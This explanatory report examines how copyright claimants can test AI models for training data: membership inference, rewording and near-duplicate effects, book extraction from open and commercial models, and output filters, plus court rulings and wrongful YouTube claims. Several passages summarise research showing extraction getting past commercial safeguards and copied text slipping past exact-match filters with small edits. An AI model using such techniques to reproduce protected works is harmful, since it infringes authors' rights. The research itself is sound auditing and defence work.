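| Copies in the training data | Average gain over the excluded partner | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

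The gain is nearly proportional to the number of copies. The detection rates are rough, because each level with repeated copies had only about 100 pairs and the threshold depends on one or two of the excluded papers. Still, this kind of test is clearly more likely to work on a much-copied poem than on the little-read novel.

The trace also fades as training continues. For documents used near the start of the stage, at most 21% of the initial gain remained at the end. But their initial gain was much larger, because the model changes more per step early in the stage, so in the finished model they were about as detectable as documents used late. This might not hold under a different training schedule.

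Developers then turn such a model into an assistant by training it on example conversations, human or machine preferences, and tasks with checkable answers. After the researchers put both models through the institute's full recipe for this training, 89% of the average gain remained, while the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The AUC fell most for the documents that had been easiest to identify, such as StackExchange posts, where it dropped from 0.962 to 0.745.

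These figures all come from one small model and one stage of its training. Larger models tend to memorise more, so they may be easier to test. But each inserted document began at the start of one of the model's reading windows, which probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary training data.

### Rewording the training data

A developer that wanted to defeat these tests could reword its training data. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, using a method called SAGE. A language model writes three new versions of each prose passage, and the software keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing few words with the original. SAGE leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on the reworded texts and tested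 it with the originals.

The outcome depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. LoRA leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the average AUC of eight membership tests was between 0.66 and 0.69 on the original texts, depending on their source, and between 0.56 and 0.60 after rewording. When the researchers also removed names, numbers, dates and the documents' structure, the average fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. The reference ratio kept a higher AUC than the other scores, though on Wikipedia articles it fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

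When the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording. Full fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace, and rewording removes only part of it.

Rewording didn't make the training less useful. AI judges gave the models' answers to questions about the material an average score of 52.8 after training on reworded text and 49.5 after training on the original. But the model scored 47.8 without either kind of training, so the questions were not very sensitive to training of any kind. An auditor might recover some of the lost signal by testing several rewordings of a suspected text, which Ertan and colleagues suggest as future work. A developer would also need a copy of the original to reword it, and the developer's records might show evidence of that copy even if tests of the model don't.

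### Near-duplicates

Web pages often have near-duplicates. For example, newspapers print the same agency report with different headlines, and other sites mirror or lightly edit it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that membership tests often mistake a close neighbour of a training example for the example itself. In September 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this problem with real news.

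Researchers collected 200 news articles that had near-duplicates and fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model, randomly varying which of the articles were in the training data. A membership inference test was almost perfect in the usual laboratory setting, where an absent article's near-duplicates are also absent. The researchers set the test's thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. When they left the articles out but included their near-duplicates, the test wrongly classified 99.70% of the absent articles as training data. With one threshold for all articles instead of a separate one for each, it misclassified 61%. The false-positive rate for articles without near-duplicates stayed at about 1%.

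After the researchers deleted the closest duplicates (similarity above 0.80) from the training data and retrained the model, the less similar related texts that remained still caused false positives in 92% to 99% of cases, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. Reworded versions with little shared vocabulary caused false positives in only 10% of cases. Like the SAGE results, this suggests that the tests mostly respond to wording.

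For copyright, this error is sometimes harmless. If a developer trained on any newspaper's printing of an agency report, it copied the agency's words, and the agency may not care which printing it was. The test detected with an AUC of 0.98 whether some version of an article was in the training data. The exact source matters when one newspaper licensed its version to the developer and another is suing, or when the text the developer used is a lawful quotation. The fine-tuned models retained a much stronger trace than OLMo 2 did after a single exposure, so the 99.70% result can't be assumed to hold for large models in general.

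### Testing with outputs alone

Most of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only the text a model generates. The test prompts the model with the start of a document, collects many continuations and measures how much of the true ending appears in them. Coverage is the share of words in the true ending that belong to a run of at least L words that also occurs in the model's continuation.

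Suppose the true ending is "the heron counted his letters twice and went home" and the model writes "the heron counted his letters and flew home". With L = 3, the shared run is "the heron counted his letters", so coverage is 5/9, or 56%. The researchers can use the highest coverage across all the continuations, because a model rarely reproduces an unfamiliar text closely by accident. More continuations tend to improve the results.

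On a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, this method had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for an earlier method that used only text. On several benchmarks, it matched or beat tests that use the model's probabilities. It is the most promising test here for outsiders, because anyone with an account can run it. But the Wikipedia benchmark compares articles written before 2017 with articles written after 2023, a kind of split that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles. The method worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o, from 2024, than on GPT-3.5.

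Most image generators learn to remove artificial noise from pictures, so their counterpart to a language model's loss is the error they make when removing noise from a particular picture. An outsider can compute this error for a model that anyone can download. Midjourney's customers receive only finished pictures, so the illustrator couldn't compute it for her heron.

Near-duplicates can be an even greater problem for pictures. Liu and colleagues tested classifiers, which label pictures. When the training data already contained eight altered copies of a picture, adding the original made little difference to the model, and the test's ability to detect the original fell from the equivalent of an AUC of about 0.78 to about 0.56. Language models kept more of a trace of the exact text. Midjourney generates pictures, so neither these figures nor those from OLMo 2 show how well a test would work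 on it. But cropped reposts of the illustrator's drawing are online, so she would still have to account for near-duplicates.

### What courts have used instead

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models over its use of books. The *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dated June 23, 2025, describes how an Anthropic co-founder obtained 196,640 books he knew were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another. The order cites exhibits and expert statements for these findings. Ertan and colleagues note that the decision rested on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behavior.

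Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that the judge held that training on the books was fair use, but allowed the authors' claims over the pirated copies to proceed toward trial. The outcome depended on how Anthropic had obtained its copies. A membership test would have added little, because a model trained on a purchased book behaves like one trained on a pirated copy of the same text.

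The September 2026 order in the studios' case against Midjourney also relies on records. The two sides had agreed on the procedure, so it was not a contested ruling. PayAuthors reports that Midjourney must supply a manifest of the files and any embeddings of them that it has kept. The studios can question under oath the person who declares the data complete, and the two sides share the costs of transfer and storage.

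Once they have the files, the studios' experts can search them for film stills with the same hashes and embeddings that find copies on a platform, so they no longer have to infer training from the model's behaviour. The search would still miss some heavily cropped pictures and pictures within pictures, but an expert can check each match by eye, and a judge can look at the matching file.

Plaintiffs who get access to training data may still have a lot of work to do. In Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of artists is suing four companies, including Midjourney. According to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, Runway, which makes image and video generators, handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B, a very large public collection of links to captioned images. Stability AI provided about 100 terabytes. The artists complain that Stability AI's data came as more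 than 260,000 objects without a manifest, and that the company wouldn't explain which files belonged to which model. Stability AI replies that it produced the data as it ordinarily keeps it, and disputes that the artists' existing requests cover a guide to the data. The artists also said they had trouble finding a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify.

Claimants may not get all the data either. In June 2025 a magistrate judge in the Andersen case refused to make Midjourney hand over datasets other than LAION, because they were not relevant to the artists' copyright claims as then written. The artists could ask again if they could explain how the content of those datasets was relevant to Midjourney's fair-use defence. Until then, an artist whose picture had reached Midjourney only by another route would not find it in the LAION files the company produced.

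## Memorised text and the filters that block it

A claimant who can't get the training data can try to make the model reproduce it, which researchers call extraction. If a language model outputs a long, distinctive passage from a novel, and the passage wasn't in the prompt or fetched from the web, the developer almost certainly trained the model on those words. A statistical membership test gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that a text is a little more probable than expected, which often has other explanations.

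Failing to extract a book from a model does not show that the model wasn't trained on it. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that less than 0.4% of the novel was extractable from any model they tested, at the thresholds they reported for it.

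### How readily a model recites a book

Cooper and colleagues take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

p = p(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × p(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × p(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

If the model gives every correct token a 90% probability, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a user would need about 200 attempts on average to get one exact copy. The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

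Membership tests use the same probabilities, but extraction requires much higher ones. A p of 0.1% corresponds to an average loss of 0.14 per token. A fairly predictable text with a loss of 0.90 per token would have a p of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

To check the threshold, the researchers ran the test on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one novel, leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, the highest p among about 62,000 passages was roughly one in 10 quadrillion, ten trillion times below the threshold. Nobody knows the exact false-positive rate for a particular book and model, but it hardly matters when the gap is that large.

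Extracting a passage from a model shows that the model trained on those words, but not which copy of them it trained on. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model could reproduce a few passages that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were quotations from the Bible, a Barack Obama speech and other widely copied texts.

The researchers tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They chose half the books at random and the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time and measured coverage, the share of the book that falls inside at least one extractable passage. With a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage for two of the books was:

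| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on Books3. Most models memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced an almost exact copy of the whole book. Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorised. At the 0.1% threshold, about 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from a Qwen model.

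Averages hide this variation between books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. A defendant could cite that figure to call memorisation rare, which would be true of the collection but badly misleading about *1984*. Cooper and colleagues argue that the variation also makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because the amount of copying may differ greatly between the writers in a class.

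The result also depends on how much text the researchers supply. In Llama 3.1 70B, 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

### Commercial models

Companies add safeguards to the models they sell, so results from open-weight models may not apply to them. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The best run on each model recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% (still about 3,200 words) from GPT-4.1.

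Those were extreme cases. The researchers tried thirteen books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. A novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, yielded nothing. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, and newer models have replaced all four. But the safeguards clearly had gaps. In December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, the researchers found that extraction still worked on some of the systems.

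### Checking output against an index

A developer can check the model's text before the user sees it. *Obliviate* (2025) reports that companies rely mainly on filters, such as those in Microsoft's Azure service, and on training models not to produce copyrighted content.

A developer can build a text filter by cutting each protected work into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The nine-word sentence "the heron counted his letters twice and went home" gives five runs. The filter cuts the model's output in the same way and looks up each run among those from the protected works. If enough match, the system can stop, generate a different answer or have the text rewritten. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reportedly blocks exact matches longer than 150 characters (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*).

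A large library produces billions of runs, so developers can store them in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that isn't there. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software applies several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it applies the same functions and checks the bits at the positions they pick. If any bit is 0, the run is certainly not in the index. If all are 1, the run is probably there, but other runs may have set those bits.

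With 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions, the chance that a given bit is still 0 after the software has added everything is about e^(−7/10), or 49.7%. A run that isn't in the index causes a false alarm only if all seven of its bits are 1, which has a probability of

(1 − e^(−7/10))⁷ ≈ 0.503⁷ ≈ 0.8%

At this rate, a 100,000-word novel takes up about 125 kilobytes, roughly a fifth of the size of its text. But a 500-word answer contains 496 runs, so the filter would raise about four false alarms on a completely original answer. Requiring several matches in a row solves this, because if false alarms are independent, the chance of one on each of three given consecutive runs is about one in two million.

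The harder errors come from correct matches. If a protected book quotes a Bible verse, the filter treats the verse like any other passage in the book. Names can also cause such errors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the full name of a fundamentalist Mormon church, at 62 characters, exceeded their stricter limit of 50.

### What exact matching misses

If the model writes "the heron counted his post twice and went home", eight of the nine words are unchanged, but no run of five words matches, because every such run includes the new word, "post". A translation shares no runs with the original. Changes to capitals, spacing or punctuation also break matches unless the software standardises the text first. That is easy to do, but there is no similarly simple fix for paraphrase or translation.

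Copied text may need only small changes to get past a filter. MemFree, an early filter that Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2022, works while the model is writing. If the next token would complete a run in the index, MemFree blocks that token and uses the next most likely one. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested it on news articles, it sometimes prevented an exact match only by dropping a word ending and adding a stray space, leaving the wording otherwise almost the same.

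BloomScrub checks the text after the model has finished writing it. It uses a Bloom filter of 25-character runs to find copied passages and joins overlapping matches, which also catches some passages stitched together from short quotations. A second language model then gets a list of these passages and rewrites the text to change them. BloomScrub repeats this process until no long quotation remains, and it can refuse to answer if rewriting fails.

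The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on news articles so that it would recite them, then gave it the opening of each article. The results for 28,000 *New York Times* articles were:

| Protection | Longest overlap with the real continuation, in characters | Relevance of the answer, out of 5 | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 3.0 | 47.9% |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 2.9 | 44.2% |
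| MemFree | 73 | 2.8 | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 2.9 | 47.8% |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 2.6 | Not reported |

BloomScrub cut the share of answers containing a quotation of more than 100 characters from about a fifth to almost zero. But 10.9% of its answers still had a quotation of more than 50 characters, as did 5.6% for a second set of articles, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The version that refuses eliminated these too, which implies that it refused about one request in nine for the first set and one in eighteen for the second. These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where few people paste in the opening of an article and ask for the rest.

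BloomScrub's guarantee covers only verbatim quotation, and the researchers describe paraphrase as an open problem. The system paraphrases protected text until its filter finds no more matches, so passing the filter is weak evidence that the answer is no longer derived from that text. This matters less for a news report, which has thin copyright protection, than for a novel.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) needs no list of protected works. It runs two models together, a capable one that may have trained on copyrighted books and a "safe" one trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the capable model as it can within a set limit on how far the blend may depart from the safe one.

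The budget is counted in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Following the capable model uses almost none of the budget where the two models agree. If the capable model is 99% sure of the next word in a novel and the safe model gives that word 1%, following the capable model uses about 4.5 units. Reciting a memorised passage would take many such steps, so the budget soon runs out and the output then mostly follows the safe model's probabilities.

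The tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels and six measures of copying, which covered near-duplicates as well as exact matches. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the capable model and the safe one. For example, if the capable model scored 40 for copying and the safe one 4, closing 75% of the gap would give a score of 13. Fluency and factual accuracy reportedly stayed close to the original, and the method took about 1.1 times as long in one pairing. However, the budget limits an average over all the answers the system might give, so the method makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out.

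*SCOPE* (2025) adjusts the model's internal activity instead. In the paper's tests, this reduced copying more than MemFree did on average, with little loss of general ability.

Any of these methods may fail to stop a model from retelling a protected story. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered no passage long enough to count, but the model wrote its own version of the opening, with the same characters and much the same events. An exact-match filter would probably let most of that text through. Yet Judge Stein let the authors' claims against OpenAI proceed over outputs that included some about the same series.

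### What courts have made of memorisation

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether an AI model can itself be an infringing copy.

The London case was Getty Images v. Stability AI, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main copyright question left was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. The law firm CMS explains that the High Court accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, but found on November 4 that Stable Diffusion did not embody any copies of Getty's works.

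Getty has permission to appeal. It argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In Munich, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to the blog TechnoLlama, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced them in reply to simple questions, such as a request for the chorus of a named song. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court also held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, although GEMA could not identify the specific data that stored them.

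The court therefore found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the output. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training material but not the training itself. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what the chatbot produced. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 and that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending in Munich's higher regional court.

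The Munich court extended this reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, whose software generates songs. The court ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in compressed form, with some loss of detail (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

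The Munich and London rulings differ in their legal reasoning, which The Freelance sees as a direct contradiction, but the evidence also differed. GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics, while the London judge found no copies inside Stable Diffusion. A finding about one image generator also doesn't settle how a court should treat a language model that can write out *Harry Potter*.

Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in the first two US cases decided about training language models on books both remarked that the authors had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their works. Evidence like the *Harry Potter* results could let some authors show this. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce the text than when someone has to work hard to get it.

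### Whether a filter answers a claim about the model

A filter changes what users see but not the model's weights. RTÉ reports that the Munich court held the plaintiffs entitled to compensation for the reproduction of lyrics in the models as well as in the outputs. On that reasoning, even a filter that blocked all lyrics from ChatGPT's outputs would not remove the claim over the copies in its weights.

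A filter is still worth having against claims over infringing outputs. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. In the United States, a filter might also help against the claim about the model itself. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model has memorised a work but produces only non-infringing outputs, its developer has a strong argument for fair use.

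That argument is harder to make for open-weight models, because the developer releases the weights to the public and can't make anyone keep a filter on. If a court decided that Llama 3.1 70B contained a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download could count as distributing a copy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of actual loss, and a court could order infringing copies destroyed.

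Filters also make it harder to prove that a model contains memorised text, since an outsider who can't extract the text has no direct evidence of it. A court would need to give the claimant's experts access to the model without its filter.

Changing the model's weights would address that claim more directly. *Obliviate* does this by training a model further so that it stops reproducing chosen texts. But the developer would then have to show that the text was gone and not just harder to extract, and failing to extract it is poor evidence of that. For example, most of *Beloved* seemed to be missing from Llama 3.1 70B until the researchers used longer prompts.

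## False matches and false claims

When a text filter blocks a Bible verse because a protected novel quotes it, the software has matched the words correctly. The mistake is that the list of protected passages includes the verse, which the novelist doesn't own. Better matching would not prevent this error or many wrongful copyright claims.

Suppose the illustrator's heron is in a platform's reference library. A wrongful claim could come about in three ways:

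| Error | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector matches the wrong work | Another artist's stork in a postman's cap matches the heron | A better detector or a higher threshold |
| The match is right, but the use is lawful | A parody shows the heron on strike | Someone who can judge the use |
| The claimant doesn't own the reference work | A stranger registers the heron and claims the illustrator's own post | Proof of ownership before registration |

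A wrongful claim is a matching error only if the algorithm matched the wrong work. Detector benchmarks measure only these errors, so a detector with a perfect score could still produce many wrongful claims.

### False matches in a large library

The expected number of false matches for each upload is the number of registered works, N, times the pair-level false-match rate, p:

expected false matches per upload = N × p

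| Registered works | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 |

If a system compares each upload with ten million works, and each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, uploads will average one false match each. At one in a billion, the average falls to 0.01, but a platform that receives a million uploads a day would still get 10,000 false matches a day.

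This formula holds even if the comparisons are not independent, but it gives the number of false matches, not the number of affected uploads. If a photograph of a plain white mug falsely matches 200 registered photographs of mugs, that makes 200 false matches but only one affected upload. The number of affected uploads can therefore be well below N × p, though never above it.

Such low rates are also hard to measure. In their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues set their image thresholds by comparing 27,684 unregistered pictures with a library of 98,985, about 2.7 billion comparisons in all. At a rate of one in a billion, only about three of those would be false matches, too few to set a threshold with any confidence. The lowest rate they report is one in 100 million, so an operator with ten million works would have to extrapolate to a lower one.

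### Near-copies in a catalogue

Most of the false matches in the benchmark came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, rather than from chance. Leaving these near-copies in the library eliminated the challenge winner's lead over PDQ and had much the same effect on the other methods.

The researchers tested ten methods on both the cleaned and uncleaned libraries, using thresholds at which about 1% of unregistered pictures should match something. In the cleaned library, the methods detected between 40% and 76% of altered copies. In the uncleaned library, nine of them detected between 17% and 24%, and the tenth had no usable threshold. For an operator with a catalogue like this, grouping the versions of a design under one entry matters more than the choice of detector.

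The researchers tried to reduce false matches from DINOv2-S and PDQ by counting how many small features lined up between the two pictures, as software does to confirm a partial copy. With the same limit on false matches during calibration, DINOv2-S detected 60.9% of copies with the check and 61.2% without it. A lenient version of the check removed about four in ten of the remaining false matches and lowered detection by less than one percentage point. But a version strict enough to remove every false match during calibration cut detection to 20.6%. The check has trouble rejecting two pictures of the same phone-case design because their shared design makes the features line up very well.

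Music has the same problem. Some recordings in the benchmark's music archive had two identifiers. When the researchers corrected for this, Chromaprint's detection rate rose from 36.4% to 70.4%.

### An audit of Content ID

Outsiders can't inspect Content ID's library, but they can test the system by uploading music whose legal status they know. *Out of Tune?* (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert) reports a test of this kind with several thousand private videos. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) gives details, but it is a preliminary draft and its figures may still change.

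In a test using excerpts from 4,000 copyrighted recordings, Content ID claimed 2,186 and named the right work in 97.9% of those claims. It also claimed 359 of 790 recordings of old classical music. The compositions were out of copyright, and YouTube's rules made the recordings ineligible for Content ID claims because they had Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them.

The researchers conclude that the matching is accurate and that the main problem is incomplete or unverified ownership data. The classical results only partly support this. The 359 classical videos drew 417 claims, and 93% named the right composition, but every one named the wrong recording. For example, a 1960s performance of a Bach suite might match a 2010 recording by someone else. In 295 of the claims, the claimant asserted rights in a recording. These look like matching errors, since two careful performances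 of the same score sound much alike. The other 122 asserted rights in compositions that nobody owns any more.

Even this division is uncertain, because YouTube shows an uploader the label on a reference file but not the file itself. If someone had registered one of the free recordings under another name, a correct match would have led to a false ownership claim.

Some claims seem to go beyond carelessness. One publisher was named on 81 of the 417 claims, and the claims by that publisher and its affiliates relied on wrong information about composers, such as a Haydn piece labelled as Bartók's. The researchers say the pattern is consistent with copyfraud, the practice of falsely claiming copyright in work that is free to use.

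The 45% error rate applies to classical recordings that should never receive a claim, so it doesn't mean that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrong. But a separate test suggests that bad ownership data is common elsewhere too. Among claims on early twentieth-century compositions that were still under copyright in the EU but no longer in the United States, 49% still covered the United States. YouTube doesn't ask owners when their rights expire, so it relies on them to update their entries. In its first transparency report, YouTube (2021) acknowledged that without substantial work by owners, errors in this data could affect lawful expression.

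### Samantha Shokin's recording

In *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media that Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. Her video slowly gained about 125,000 views on YouTube. In summer 2026 she discovered that dozens of electronic tracks used her voice, because a company called Loopmasters was selling the recording in a sample pack. Loopmasters apologised and gave her royalties.

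In October, YouTube took down the video and put a copyright strike on Shokin's channel after a company called Media Nov Records sent a removal request. A user with three active strikes can lose the channel. Media Nov says it runs 500 YouTube channels, and those that 404 Media examined were full of repetitive electronic music with AI-generated pictures. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that the company's website dates it to 1996, but the Irish company register dates it to October 2025.

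The request was probably automated, since Media Nov advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognises its clients' music. The copyright lawyer Alfred Steiner told 404 Media that the company was probably taking down far more than it had a right to.

Shokin sent YouTube two counter-notifications, the formal reply to a removal request. YouTube rejected both, telling her that it was unclear whether she had a valid reason and that she should contact the copyright holder, which in practice meant Media Nov. Media Nov did not reply to her or to Loopmasters. She told 404 Media that she couldn't get in touch with a human being.

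Media Nov replied after 404 Media wrote to it. The company blamed its spam folder for its earlier silence and asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later, it withdrew the request, saying the video had earned no revenue and had no views. YouTube restored the video about 24 hours later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). Media Nov did not give up any of its alleged rights and said it intended to take legal action.

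It never said which work in its catalogue had matched. It mentioned the composer Philip Koutev, who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963, and said that it held certain rights in the music. A track in the catalogue may also have sampled Shokin's voice. In that case the software would have matched the sound correctly, and the only error would be the claim of ownership.

Publicity is a common remedy in such cases. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, describe public complaints as one of the main ways YouTube creators can challenge the platform's power. Complaining publicly works best for people who already have an audience or can interest a journalist.

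### Why few disputes doesn't mean few errors

YouTube's transparency report for 2025, which Van der Sar summarises, gives these figures for Content ID:

| Stage | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Further appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that went far enough for the owner to have to sue or give up | 10,698 |
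| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

Uploaders therefore won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. Suppose every win means that the claim was wrong, and let d be the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute. Then

share of claims that are wrong = 0.35% / d

If uploaders dispute every wrong claim, 0.35% of claims are wrong. If they dispute one wrong claim in ten, 3.5% are wrong, and if they dispute one in fifty, about 17% are. YouTube's figures don't show what share of wrong claims uploaders dispute.

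It is probably low, for several reasons. In more than 90% of claims, the owner chooses to leave the video up and earn money from it, so an uploader who earns nothing from advertising loses nothing. A dispute goes first to the claimant, who has 30 days to answer. An uploader who loses and appeals may receive a formal removal request and a strike, which is a serious risk for someone who makes a living from the channel. Many people also don't know whether their use is lawful.

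Uploaders dispute more when they have more to lose. Requests through YouTube's public web form remove the video, and uploaders contested 9.9% of those removals, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the difference is that the web form also attracts more abuse. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of web form requests to be probable false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools.

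Some wins, however, are weak evidence that the claim was wrong, because a claimant who doesn't reply in time loses by default. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the claimant released eight and let the other 21 expire. So 0.35% isn't strictly a minimum error rate, but the undisputed errors probably far outnumber the undeserved wins. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, concluded from the first set of figures that overblocking was real.

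### What the law rewards

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects platforms from damages over their users' uploads. To keep that protection, a platform must respond to removal notices and have a policy against repeat infringers. When a notice arrives, most companies will remove the video first, because ignoring a valid notice could expose them to heavy damages, while obeying a false one usually just annoys a user.

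Counter-notifications are supposed to correct this. Once a platform receives a valid one, it can restore the video without risk unless the claimant sues within 10 to 14 business days. Steiner made this point about Shokin's case, and it means fear of liability doesn't fully explain why YouTube rejected her replies. Filing a counter-notification can be intimidating, though, because uploaders must give their name and address, accept the authority of a federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.

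False notices carry a penalty too, but it is weak. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing owes damages, including legal fees. In Lenz v. Universal, a dispute over a home video of a toddler dancing to Prince, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it also held that an honest belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable. It is hard to prove that a company knew a notice was false if its software sent the notice without human review. The penalty also applies only to legal notices, so it doesn't cover most claims on YouTube, which are made through Content ID under YouTube's own rules. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, which could deter bulk senders more than the threat of lawsuits that are rarely brought.

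Sending notices costs very little. Fifteen years ago, Google received 250,000 removal requests a year. In 2025 it received more than five billion, and TorrentFreak attributes most of the recent surge to one firm, Link-Busters.

A company that is already in court has even more reason to remove recordings before checking the claims against them. Universal Music Group is suing DistroKid, which delivers independent musicians' recordings to streaming services. In October 2026 DistroKid confirmed that it had removed a small number of recordings after claims from Universal, according to ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026). Josh Sahunta, a musician in Nashville, had his royalties frozen without being told what he had allegedly infringed. The claims may be justified, but he can't contest a match without that information.

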